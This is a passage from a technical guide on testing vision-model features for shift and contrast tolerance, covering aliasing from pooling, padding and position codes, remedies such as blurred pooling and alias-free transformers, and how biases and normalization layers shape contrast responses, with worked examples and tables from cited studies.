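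At every step, the tester should keep both the whole feature map and its pooled value. To compare two maps, the tester moves the second one back by the distance the object travelled and measures the remaining difference. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, use this kind of shift-compensated error to measure how much a one-pixel shift changes the maps inside a network. Pooled values can be compared directly, since they shouldn't change when the object moves.

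An object on a plain background is the easiest to move. Shifting a whole photograph exposes a strip at one edge that has to be filled. A cyclic shift fills it with the pixels pushed off the opposite edge, which keeps every pixel value but creates a seam. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) gets the same effect by tiling copies of the photograph and cutting out a displaced window. A crop shift cuts two overlapping windows from one larger photograph. It has no seam and resembles a small camera movement, but new scenery enters at one edge, and the feature may respond to that.

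### Convolution moves with the image, but subsampling doesn't

In one dimension, a convolutional filter with the same weights $w_k$ at every position turns a row of inputs $x$ into

$$y_i=\sum_k w_k\,x_{i+k}.$$

If the whole input moves $s$ places to the right, the input at position $i$ becomes $x_{i-s}$, and the output becomes $\sum_k w_k\,x_{i+k-s}=y_{i-s}$, which is the old output moved $s$ places to the right. ReLU acts on each position separately, so its output moves by the same amount. In a network made only of convolutions and ReLUs, on an image without borders, every map would move exactly with the object, and the average of each map would stay the same.

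Real networks differ from this in that they discard positions between layers, their images have edges, and some of their weights or inputs depend on absolute position.

The first departure is subsampling. Networks shrink their maps as they go deeper, often by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The table shows max-pooling applied to a row of eight values, with windows two values wide and placed two apart (a "stride" of 2). As the row shifts left, values that leave on the left return on the right.

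| Shift | Row | After max-pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |

At shift 0 every window falls on a matching pair. At shift 1 every window straddles a boundary and includes a 1, so the pattern disappears from the map and the average doubles. At shift 2 the windows line up with the pairs again. Engineers call this aliasing. Detail too fine for the coarser grid alters the values that remain, in a way that depends on where the grid falls. A convolution that moves its filter two pixels at a time has the same problem.

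The pooled value can therefore change with position too. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues showed this by shifting handwritten digits in small networks that average each map over all positions before classifying. Accuracy rose and fell regularly, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling width, for widths of 2, 3 and 4. Successive stages multiply the period. VGG-16 halves its maps five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to keep the windows aligned at every stage. The fine sweep has to cover that distance, because testing only shifts of 32 and 64 pixels would miss aliasing altogether.

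Modern concern with this problem goes back to Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They reported that moving an image by a single pixel could drastically change the output of the convolutional networks of the time, even though the networks had convolutional layers and had been trained on shifted copies of images. They attributed this to network designers ignoring a standard rule of signal processing, that a signal should be blurred before it is subsampled. They also found that the networks coped better with shifts of typical images than of unusual ones. Training on shifted copies had taught the networks to tolerate shifts of familiar kinds of images, whereas an invariant system would tolerate shifts of any pattern.

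### Image borders and position-specific weights

A filter three pixels wide, centred on the first pixel of a row, reaches one pixel past the edge. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding. The zeros allow a network to detect the edge even when the image is uniform. For example, if a filter adds up three neighbouring values in a row of five 1s, with one zero on either side, the output is 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. Applying the filter again, with the same padding, gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. The input was uniform, but after two layers the output is different at the edge, next to the edge and in the middle. Each further layer can carry the difference one position further in.

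Padding can also hide an object from a filter. Suppose only the right-hand weight of a three-wide filter is nonzero, so that each output copies the input value immediately to its right. With one zero of padding, the filter misses an object at the far left of the row, because the response would fall one place beyond the edge of the output. It responds to the object at every other position. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*, describe a remedy by Kayhan and van Gemert, who widened the padding from one zero to two so that every weight of a three-wide filter is applied to every pixel. According to Biscione and Bowers, this stopped networks from learning shortcuts based on an object's absolute location and made them more tolerant of shifts on small images of 32 by 32 pixels.

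Some layers have separate weights for different positions. After VGG-16's last pooling step, a standard 224-pixel image is reduced to a map of 7 by 7 positions. The next layer has a separate weight for each channel at each of these 49 positions, so a dog-head response on the left goes through different weights from the same response on the right. The network's output may therefore change even if the channel responds equally strongly to the dog head in both places.

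Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured how much these weights matter. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, gave it new final layers for 160 of the classes, and shifted test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction. With a conventional position-specific layer, accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points from its value at the centre. When they replaced that layer with an average over each map, followed by a single layer of class weights, it fell by 6 points. Accuracy fell by 5 points in a version that also fed averages from earlier layers to the classifier, but by 9 in a version that kept the unpooled maps alongside the averages. The simplest averaged version had 82,080 trainable weights instead of 5.2 million, and its accuracy over all positions was slightly higher (66.4% against 64%).

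So position-specific weights account for a third or slightly more of the loss in this network. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the rest to the pooling steps. Their tiled images can't fully separate the effect of pooling from other causes, because a shift large enough to push the central object past the edge also splits it across a seam.

### How position tolerance grows through AlexNet

These mechanisms imply that single units should be sensitive to position, but not how sensitive. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, measured this sensitivity in AlexNet as a physiologist would measure it in a neuron. Their 362 images showed 51 simple white shapes, at most 32 pixels wide, on a black background in up to eight orientations. They shifted the shapes sideways in two-pixel steps across 100 pixels. In each convolutional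 channel, they recorded the unit at the centre of the map rather than the channel's average.

For every position, they computed the overall size of the response, which shows where in the image the unit responds at all. They also computed the correlation between the unit's responses to all the shapes at that position and its responses to the same shapes at the centre, which shows whether it still responds more strongly to the same shapes.

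A unit can still respond strongly after a position shift even when its shape preferences have changed completely, so measuring only response size can make it look robust when it isn't. Unit 113 in the second layer appeared to prefer shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation between its responses to the shapes before and after the shift was near zero. The photographs that activate the unit most show that it responds to lines at a particular angle, and a shape with a point at the upper left happens to put such a line in the right place.

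To get one number per unit, Pospisil and colleagues define translation invariance as

$$\text{TI}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)},$$

where $p_i$ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position $i$. Perfectly preserved preferences give 1 and unrelated preferences give 0. With only two positions it is the ordinary correlation. With more, positions where the responses vary a lot count for more than positions where the unit hardly responds. Suppose that the responses at two positions correlate perfectly and have standard deviations of 4, while the responses at a third position have a standard deviation of 0.4 and correlate with neither. The plain average of the three correlations is 0.33, but TI is $16/(16+1.6+1.6)\approx 0.83$.

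TI measures relative tolerance only, so it is best to report the size of the response as well.

TI rose steadily with depth. In the second layer, the correlation typically collapsed after small shifts, well within the region where the units still responded. In the fourth layer, it followed the size of the response more closely, and in the seventh it hardly fell even when the shapes moved by more than their own width. The median TI of the units roughly matched or exceeded that of 39 neurons from V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual pathway, only in the last four of AlexNet's eight layers. The fourth layer's average correlation curve also had small notches eight pixels apart. This matches the spacing of the second layer's positions in the image, so the notches are probably the same periodic effect as in the pooling example.

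The architecture alone did not produce this tolerance. In an AlexNet with the same convolution and pooling but random weights, units in the final layers very rarely reached the median TI of those layers in the trained network. This is consistent with the comparison of trained and random VGG-19 networks in the previous section.

The results for the deep layers call for caution for two reasons. First, the shapes were far from the images that drive those units most strongly. Among the ten units per layer with the most V4-like preferences, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers 2 to 4, but four to five times as much in layers 6 and 7, and over eight times as much in layer 8. A high TI in those deep layers therefore describes the ranking of a unit's responses to weak inputs. Second, the researchers left out units that responded to very few of the shapes.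 Across all layers, 13% of units gave zero to every shape and another 7% responded to exactly one. The most specific units are therefore missing from the results, which matters for any comparison of specificity with tolerance.

The choice of measure also matters, because a score based on whether a unit still fires can miss a change in what the unit prefers, as unit 113 shows. Pospisil and colleagues mention two earlier studies that applied Goodfellow's firing-rate score, which is of this kind, to networks like AlexNet. One found that the score, averaged over several kinds of transformation, rose weakly and irregularly with depth. The other found no trend.

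Whether position shifts are an especially hard test depends on how their size is matched to that of other changes, such as rotations. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, chose shifts, size changes and rotations that altered the pixels by the same total amount. They recorded 127 neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex in response to ten objects on a black background. The neurons' preferences among the objects survived small changes of every type about equally well. After large changes, preferences remained significantly correlated in 42% of neurons for position and size, compared with 28% for rotations. The neural network VGG-16 showed a similar ordering.

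On a black background, once an object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further doesn't change the total pixel difference. Pixel matching can therefore equate shifts shorter than the object (here 2.7° of visual angle for objects 5.5° long) but not a move across the frame.

### Patch grids and position features in vision transformers

A vision transformer subsamples the image and adds position codes in its first step. Cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels amounts to applying a 16-pixel-wide filter every 16 pixels, which subsamples as much as four rounds of 2×2 pooling. If an object moves by 16 pixels, the same patches appear one place along, but if it moves by eight, the patches covering it have different contents.

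*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an SAE feature for L-shaped corners in the first layer of a supervised transformer. The feature responds only when the corner sits neatly within the patch grid, not when it is split across several patches. With 16-pixel patches, shifting the corner in small steps should therefore make the response come and go every 16 pixels. When the response disappears, features for pieces of the corner may respond instead, as neighbouring curve detectors do when a curve rotates. The paper describes much broader features deeper in the network, such as one in the sixth layer that responds to the foreheads of various animals.

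Other SAE features in the same transformer respond to position itself. The paper finds them automatically and maps each one's average activation over the grid of patches. In early layers, each tends to be active in one row, one column or a single patch. In later layers, the active regions are more diffuse, probably because attention mixes information between patches. Together the position features cover the whole grid, so information about every position is available at every depth of the network.

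These position features also feed into features in later layers. In the paper, a fourth-layer feature that is active on the left side of objects draws on a broad position feature from the second layer, which combines two sharper ones from the first. If the response moves with the object's left side in a shift test, the feature describes the object, but if the response fades as the object approaches the right of the frame, the feature still partly describes position in the frame. The tester needs the patch-by-patch map because the pooled value would not show where the response moved.

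Results for position features need to be treated differently from those for object features. The dog should have no effect on a feature for the top row of patches, and a feature for "left side of the frame" should stop activating when its object moves right. A simple check is to average a feature's map over many unrelated photographs. If the average is uneven, either the feature depends on position or the object it responds to tends to appear in one part of photographs. Moving one object through all positions will distinguish the two.

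### Training on objects in one place

Since identical architectures can end up with very different tolerance to position shifts, the training images must matter. Biscione and Bowers tested this by separating what a network learns about an object from what it has learned about positions. They placed objects 50 pixels wide on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained each network on a set of objects shown only at the middle of the left edge until it classified at least 95% of them correctly, then tested it on the same pictures across the whole canvas.

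AlexNet and VGG-16 performed at chance away from the trained location when they started from random weights. They did far better when first trained on ImageNet. On handwritten letters, VGG-16 scored about 5% from random weights (guessing gives 3.8%) and 84% after ImageNet training. Of the seven networks, only DenseNet-121, in which each layer can take input directly from earlier layers, did well on most of the object sets without ImageNet training.

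ImageNet training usually includes random crops, which put objects in many positions, and Biscione and Bowers suspected that this helped networks recognise objects in new positions. To test this, they trained networks on simple objects placed all over the canvas, then taught them new objects at one location. The networks usually recognised the new objects elsewhere at well above chance. Results were worse when the new objects were more complex than the old ones, and the second round of training could undo the effect of the first. When networks trained on rendered 3D objects all over the canvas were retrained on the same objects at one location, their accuracy across the canvas fell from at least 95% to about 80%.

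To tell whether the networks had never become tolerant or had lost their tolerance, the researchers measured activations instead of answers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the next-to-last layer, let $T$ be the average similarity between an object at the original location and the same object elsewhere, and let $U$ be the average similarity between two different objects at those locations. Their index is

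$$I=\frac{T-U}{1-U}.$$

The index includes the baseline $U$ because some untrained networks produce nearly the same activations for every input. One might have $T=0.98$, which looks like excellent position tolerance, but $U$ would also be 0.98, giving $I=0$. A network with $T=0.98$ and $U=0.3$ scores 0.97. The index corrects for this lack of variation across a whole layer, as dividing by sample variance does for a single feature.

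Untrained networks nearly always scored below 0.2. After training on objects all over the canvas, the networks scored close to 1 on those objects and 0.83 on average on sets of objects they had never seen, so they had acquired a general tolerance of position. Later training on new objects at one location damaged this tolerance, and the score dropped. A feature in a base model may therefore lose its position tolerance when the model is fine-tuned on, for instance, product photographs that always show the item in the centre.

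Training VGG-16 on objects in every part of the image did not teach it to recognise each object everywhere. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine regions and trained the network on two different letters in each. It recognised each letter only in the region where it had learned it, and digits that it then learned at one location didn't transfer to others either. In another experiment, the network learned letters A to S in three quarters of the canvas. It recognised some of them in the last quarter if that quarter had been empty during training, but failed to recognise them there if it had been trained on letters T to Z in that quarter.

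The likely reason is that position had become a useful clue to the answer. Position is also a clue in photographs, though a weaker one, since clouds are usually near the top and shoes near the bottom. It would be reasonable to test features for such objects across the whole frame, even if other features in the same layer have passed.

### Blurring, adaptive grids and alias-free attention

The usual remedy is to train the network on shifted copies of its training images, which a later section covers along with other training methods. The alternatives in this section change the architecture so that the response has to move with the image.

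Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, starts from the fact that max-pooling combines two operations. The first takes the maximum over a window at every position, and the second throws away all but every second result. Only the second breaks equivariance. Zhang inserts a blur between them:

$$\text{Subsample}\circ\text{Max}\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\text{Subsample}\circ\text{Blur}\circ\text{Max}.$$

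For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, taking the maximum at every position gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The blur in this example then replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Keeping every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the row shifted by one. The maps still differ, but the average is 0.75 in both cases, whereas without the blur it jumped from 0.5 to 1.

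This repair does not always last beyond the next layer. Azulay and Weiss point out that blurring before subsampling guarantees stability only in a linear system, and nonlinear steps can bring the aliasing back. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 and applies ReLU, the original row becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the shifted row becomes all zeros, so a feature at that layer would stop responding after a one-pixel shift. Azulay and Weiss found no significant improvement in networks with blurred subsampling, which still handled typical images better than atypical ones.

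Other tests of blurring gave mixed results. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) compared activations before and after shifts of up to 10 pixels. Blurring made networks for handwritten digits more invariant in every case, but it greatly reduced invariance in a network for small colour photographs that did no subsampling. In Biscione and Bowers' test, where objects moved across most of a 224-pixel canvas, blurred pooling and wider padding each improved VGG-16 slightly on some object sets, while pretraining on ImageNet improved it much more. This is expected if blurring works by reducing aliasing, because a network trained with an object only on the left has a different problem, which is recognising the object in positions absent from its training.

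Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling changes which values the network keeps without altering the values. Ordinary subsampling always keeps the same grid, such as positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The adaptive version chooses a grid based on its values. Suppose it keeps the grid with the larger total. In 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the odd positions hold 0, 1, 0, 1 and the even ones hold 1, 1, 1, 1, so the network keeps the even ones. After a shift by one place, the four 1s are on the odd positions, so the network keeps those and the output is the same. Because the chosen grid moves with the pattern, the guarantee is exact for cyclic shifts by whole pixels. It doesn't extend to shifts by half a pixel, which alter the values.

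Vision transformers need more extensive changes. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) replace each part of the architecture whose output doesn't shift with the image. They start from XCiT, a 2021 transformer that also contains convolutions. Their network shrinks the image in several small steps instead of one large subsampling step into patches, and before each step it removes detail too fine for the next grid. A single blur strong enough for 16-pixel patches would have destroyed most of the fine detail. They also drop the position codes, a change that raised a small XCiT's ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

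Attention is the hardest part. Ordinary attention computes a weight for every pair of patches, and a shift by part of a patch changes the contents of all the patches and with them all the weights. XCiT computes a weight for every pair of channels instead. Ignoring some rescaling, the weight between channels $i$ and $j$ depends on

$$\sum_n K_{ni}\,Q_{nj},$$

where $n$ runs over all positions, and $K$ and $Q$ are two sets of weighted sums of the patch vectors. If the image moves, both columns move together, the same products appear in a different order and the total stays the same. Michaeli and Soudry prove that this also holds for shifts by a fraction of a position. The weights are therefore invariant, and mixing channels with fixed weights moves with the image just as a convolution does.

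The nonlinear steps, which caused simple blurring to fail, still have to be handled. The network converts the map to a finer grid before each one, then removes the detail that would not fit on the original grid. With this method, the guarantee is only approximate. Replacing the usual nonlinearity with a smooth polynomial would make the guarantee exact, but doing so considerably lowered accuracy.

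Michaeli and Soudry trained three versions of the XCiT-Small model on ImageNet, the original, one with adaptive sampling and one that is alias-free. The middle columns give the percentage of images whose predicted class stayed the same after a random cyclic shift. The worst-shift column gives the percentage of images that the model classified correctly at all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

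| Version | Accuracy (%) | Same answer, whole-pixel shift (%) | Same answer, half-pixel shift (%) | Accuracy at worst shift (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 69 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 487 |

Both remedies nearly eliminate the harm from whole-pixel shifts and lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. The alias-free version also handles half-pixel shifts, but training took seven times as long, mainly because of the repeated changes of grid. If features only need to be stable under whole-pixel shifts, adaptive sampling is the faster option to train. But real objects and cameras don't move in whole pixels, and real images don't wrap around. When Michaeli and Soudry used crop shifts and interpolated sub-pixel shifts instead, the alias-free model was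 still the most robust of those they tested.

### How sensitive recent models are

The original XCiT-Small in that table is an accurate model with no special protection, and its prediction changed on 8.6% of images after one random shift. On 11% of images, a worst-case figure, its prediction was correct without a shift but wrong for at least one shift of six pixels or less. A smaller version's prediction changed on 16.3% of images. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with stronger models being less sensitive to shifts.

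The type of shift can reverse which of two models is more robust. Michaeli and Soudry also tested ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, and two designs closer to convolutional networks, Swin and CvT. With crop shifts, ViT-Base lost the most accuracy. With sub-pixel shifts, it did better than Swin, CvT and the original XCiT. Comparisons of shift sensitivity between transformers and convolutional networks therefore need to specify the type of shift.

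The problem Azulay and Weiss described also appears in later networks. *Lost in Translation* (2024) argues that modern networks still handle small, realistic image changes poorly, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 support this. However, those measurements used older designs. XCiT, Swin, CvT and ViT-Base date from 2020 and 2021, and the network that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues modified in 2026 is VGG-16. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper covers a large recent model such as DINOv3, which could be steadier because of its size and training data but still cuts its images into patches.

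These figures also describe the networks' answers, which can change or hold steady independently of any one feature. The fine sweep tests a particular feature directly. Its result can be judged by comparing how much the feature's response varies over one full period of the grid with how much it varies over ordinary photographs of the same object. If the first is a small fraction of the second, aliasing is a minor problem for that feature, however unstable the network's answers are.

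## Testing features under contrast changes

A contrast test fades a picture in steps and records each feature's response at every step. As in the dog example, a pixel with value $x$ becomes $m+c\,(x-m)$. Plotting the response against $c$ gives the feature's contrast-response curve. The steps should be closest together at low contrast, where features and networks usually change most. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner, 2018) used eleven levels, seven of them at or below 15% of the original contrast.

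The test faded every picture towards the same mid-grey, $m = 0.5$ on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This brightens dark photographs. At half contrast, a photograph's average pixel value rises from 0.2 to 0.35. Setting $m$ to each photograph's own average instead keeps its average brightness constant, so any change in the feature's response comes from contrast alone.

The contrast steps should include $c=0$, a uniformly grey picture, because some features respond even to that. Suppose a feature gives 15 to a dog, 10 to the dog at half contrast and 5 to plain grey. Subtracting the 5, which has nothing to do with the dog, from both other responses lowers the feature's contrast tolerance from 0.67 to 0.5. Rounding can also distort the results, because an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, and at 1% contrast at most four of them remain. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do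 computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, modified the models they tested to accept unrounded values, because rounding errors are often larger than the faintest patterns people can see.

### Biases act as thresholds

Take a layer that has weights and a ReLU but no biases, which are the constants a network adds before the ReLU. Suppose too that the network measures pixels from mid-grey, so that a grey pixel counts as 0. Fading the picture then multiplies the whole input by $c$, and for any $c>0$

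$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(c\,\mathbf{x})\big)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x}).$$

Every response shrinks by the same factor, so absolute tolerance equals $c$. Relative tolerance is perfect because the order of preference can't change. Max-pooling and averaging scale in the same way, so the result holds for a stack of such layers. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) prove it for complete convolutional classifiers. All the class scores shrink together, so the classifier gives the same answer at any contrast, though with less confidence at lower contrast.

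Adding a bias stops a unit's response from scaling in proportion to contrast. A negative bias of size $t$ works as a threshold. If the weighted sum of the inputs (the "drive") is $d$ at full contrast, the response at contrast $c$ is $\max(0,\,c\,d-t)$. The table compares two invented units that both receive a drive of 10 from their preferred input.

| Threshold | Response at full contrast | Response at half contrast | Contrast at which the unit falls silent |
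|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% |

Halving the contrast reduces the drive to 5 for both units, which leaves the first with 44% of its response and the second with none. If the two have the same weights, the second is also more specific, since a fox that produces a drive of 5 gets a response of 4 from the first unit and none from the second. This example illustrates how making a unit specific with a high threshold can reduce its contrast tolerance. A unit can also be specific through its weights. If dogs drive it to 10 and everything else to 0, a threshold of 1 is enough.

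Thresholds also make measured specificity depend on contrast. For example, a unit with a threshold of 3 might receive drives of 10, 8 and 5 from a dog, a fox and a cat at full contrast. It responds with 7, 5 and 2 at full contrast and with 2, 1 and 0 at half contrast. Its sparseness rises from 0.24 to 0.6, although the unit has not changed. The specificity of two features can therefore be compared fairly only at the same contrast.

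A threshold can't reverse an order of preference within one layer, only produce ties at zero, but the next layer can reverse it. Suppose that at full contrast a dog gives an input of 10 to the threshold-6 unit only, and a fox gives the same input to the threshold-1 unit only. A deeper unit adds three times the response of the threshold-6 unit to the response of the threshold-1 unit. At full contrast the deeper unit gives 12 to the dog and 9 to the fox, but at half contrast it gives 0 to the dog and 4 to the fox. Relative tolerance can therefore fail deep in a network even when every early unit keeps its preferences, so the tester needs response curves for several objects, not just the preferred one.

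For an SAE feature, the encoder's own threshold, described in the first section, comes on top of those in the network.

Geng and colleagues measured how much biases reduce accuracy by training the same architectures with and without them, then testing on images multiplied by smaller and smaller numbers. One architecture was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input. Its accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was as follows:

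| Multiplier | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | 75.4 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 21.8 | 3.4 |
| Without biases | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

Removing the biases lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 1.6 percentage points and fully protects against this change. However, the protection only covers multiplying pixel values towards zero, and what zero represents depends on the network's preprocessing. If zero is black, the multiplication darkens the image as well as fading it. In that case, fading towards grey adds a constant offset to every pixel, so the proof no longer applies.

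### What normalization layers do to a fade

Most networks contain layers that rescale activations, and it's tempting to assume that these remove any change in contrast. It depends on where the layer gets its scale from. Batch normalization turns an activation $a$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. At test time the network normally uses stored values from training, which don't depend on the test image. The layer is then just one more fixed multiplication and one more bias. With $\mu=4$, $\sigma=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, an activation of 10 becomes 3. At half contrast the activation is 5 and becomes 0.5. Batch normalization has turned a fall to a half into a fall to a sixth, because subtracting the stored mean works like a threshold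 of 4. (Some methods correct for the mismatch at test time, including the one in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021).)

Layer normalization and instance normalization compute their statistics separately for each input image. Layer normalization, which is standard in transformers, uses the mean and standard deviation of all the entries in one patch's vector. Instance normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of one channel across all positions. If every activation halves, the mean and standard deviation halve too, so the normalized values don't change. For example, the vectors (10, 6, 4, 0) and (5, 3, 2, 0) both become roughly (1.4, 0.3, −0.3, −1.4).

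This works only if fading shrinks the whole vector evenly, but in a vision transformer it shrinks only the part of a patch's vector that comes from the image and leaves the position code unchanged. Suppose the image part has length 10, the position code has length 2, and the two are at right angles. At full contrast, the image part makes up 100/104 of the squared length, or 96%. At 10% contrast, its length is 1 and its share is 1/5, or 20%. Layer normalization then stretches the whole vector, including the position code, back to its usual length. The position features described in the previous section should therefore get stronger as the picture fades, while object features get weaker. These lengths are invented, but a tester can measure the real ones in any model by comparing the first-layer vectors for a photograph and for plain grey.

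The effect of a contrast change also depends on how much of the picture fades. A shadow might fade only the dog, while the lawn keeps its contrast. Instance normalization divides by the standard deviation of the whole feature map, which hardly changes, so the dog's response falls almost as much as it would without normalization. Layer normalization preserves the response better because it normalizes each patch separately. A thorough test fades the whole picture in one run and only the object in another.

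Normalizing a picture before it enters the network removes a global fade completely. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, subtract the mean of all the pixels, divide by their standard deviation, run any network, and then undo both steps on the output. They prove that every function whose output changes in brightness and contrast exactly as its input does can be written this way. They undo the steps because their networks remove noise from pictures and must return them at the original contrast. A classifier needs only the subtraction and division. The network then receives identical inputs for a picture and its faded copy, so every feature is exactly invariant to the fade, whatever layers the network has.

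The experiments tested robustness to noise, not recognition at low contrast. A transformer trained on mild noise did badly when the noise was nine times as strong, but it stayed stable when normalization was added around it. The extra steps added no measurable running time on a graphics processor. For classification, the guarantee follows from algebra. In practice, though, normalizing a picture at 1% contrast multiplies everything in it by about 100, including camera noise and rounding errors. Normalization also doesn't help when a single object loses contrast and the rest of the picture doesn't.

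### Early layers of convolutional networks

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner looked for where trained networks deal with contrast. They ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at all eleven contrast levels, through eight convolutional networks and recorded which channel had the highest activation at every position in the first five convolutional layers. For pairs of contrast levels at which the network gave the same answer, they calculated how often the same channel was highest at both levels. The table gives this share for four of the networks.

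| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Convolutional layers before the first max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 |

In Inception-V3, VGG-16, VGG-19 and a compressed version of VGG-16, the share is lowest in the last layer before the first max-pooling and highest in the fifth layer. These four networks largely kept their accuracy as contrast fell to about 40%, and Inception-V3 kept it down to 15%. The other four networks have only one convolutional layer before the first max-pooling, and their accuracy fell much faster. GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) was more accurate than VGG-16 at full contrast but clearly less accurate at 40%.

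Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner propose that the last layer before max-pooling absorbs the variation in contrast and stops it from spreading to later layers. The results for ResNet-50 don't fit this idea well. ResNet-50's share of stable winners also dips and then recovers, to 0.91 in the fifth layer compared with 0.78 for VGG-16, yet its accuracy is much more sensitive to contrast. Stable winners in the fifth layer are evidently not enough to keep accuracy stable when contrast changes.

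The measure is also narrow. It compares channels on one picture, whereas relative tolerance compares a single channel's responses to different pictures. If all the channels at a position lose 90% of their activation, the winner stays the same and the share is 1. So the study can locate layers where the pattern across channels changes, but it can't identify which features tolerate a loss of contrast.

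### Training on faded pictures

The eight networks also differed in their training, which makes it hard to attribute their results to the position of a pooling layer. To remove this difference, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, trained Inception-V3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 from scratch for ten passes through the data, under conditions as similar as they could make them. They then varied one thing at a time: the architecture, the number of convolutional layers before the first max-pooling, the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and whether the training images had random contrast.

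Training with random contrast had by far the largest effect. Every network trained this way kept its full accuracy down to 5% contrast and about half of it at 1%. Among the other networks, those trained with the Adam optimizer did better at low contrast than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The three architectures gave similar results. Networks with several layers before the first max-pooling still did slightly better than those with one, as in 2018, but this accounts for very little of the variation.

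Existing networks can also acquire this tolerance with little extra training. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner took five trained networks and trained them for five more passes, showing each image at a random contrast between 1% and 100%. They tracked ResNet-50 pass by pass, and most of its improvement came in the first. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four of the five networks before and after the extra training.

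| Network | Full contrast | 15% contrast | 5% contrast | 1% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 77 → 77 | 74 → 77 | 49 → 75 | 0 → 60 |
| ResNet-50 | 74 → 74 | 40 → 74 | 7 → 71 | 0 → 52 |
| VGG-16 | 70 → 71 | 53 → 70 | 15 → 65 | 1 → 50 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71 → 71 | 38 → 69 | 5 → 66 | 0 → 40 |

Retraining didn't reduce accuracy at full contrast, and it made the networks no better or worse on blurred or noisy pictures. At least two of them, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, did better on pictures with a colour cast. The retrained networks also did up to about 20% better on one kind of nonlinear brightness change, and at most about 2% worse on the opposite kind.

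It is much less clear what changed inside the network. The weights before and after retraining had a correlation above 99.9%, and the largest differences were in the first few layers. In ResNet-50, the layers that mix channels at a single position, without using neighbouring positions, stood out. Many filters in these layers correlated at less than 0.75 with their versions from before retraining, and their activations also differed most. But these layers behaved the same way for low-contrast pictures that the network got right as for those it got wrong, and no single unit or layer explained the improvement.

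One possible explanation is a change in thresholds, as in the example where lowering a threshold from 6 to 4 lets the second unit respond at half contrast. A network has so few biases compared with weights that such changes would barely affect an overall correlation. This is a guess, but it is easy to check. The two versions of the network are so similar that most units in one correspond to the same units in the other, so a tester can compare their contrast-response curves directly. The comparison would also show whether the features have become more tolerant or later layers have learned to use weaker responses, since the accuracy figures are compatible with both.

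### Divisive normalization and retina-like front ends

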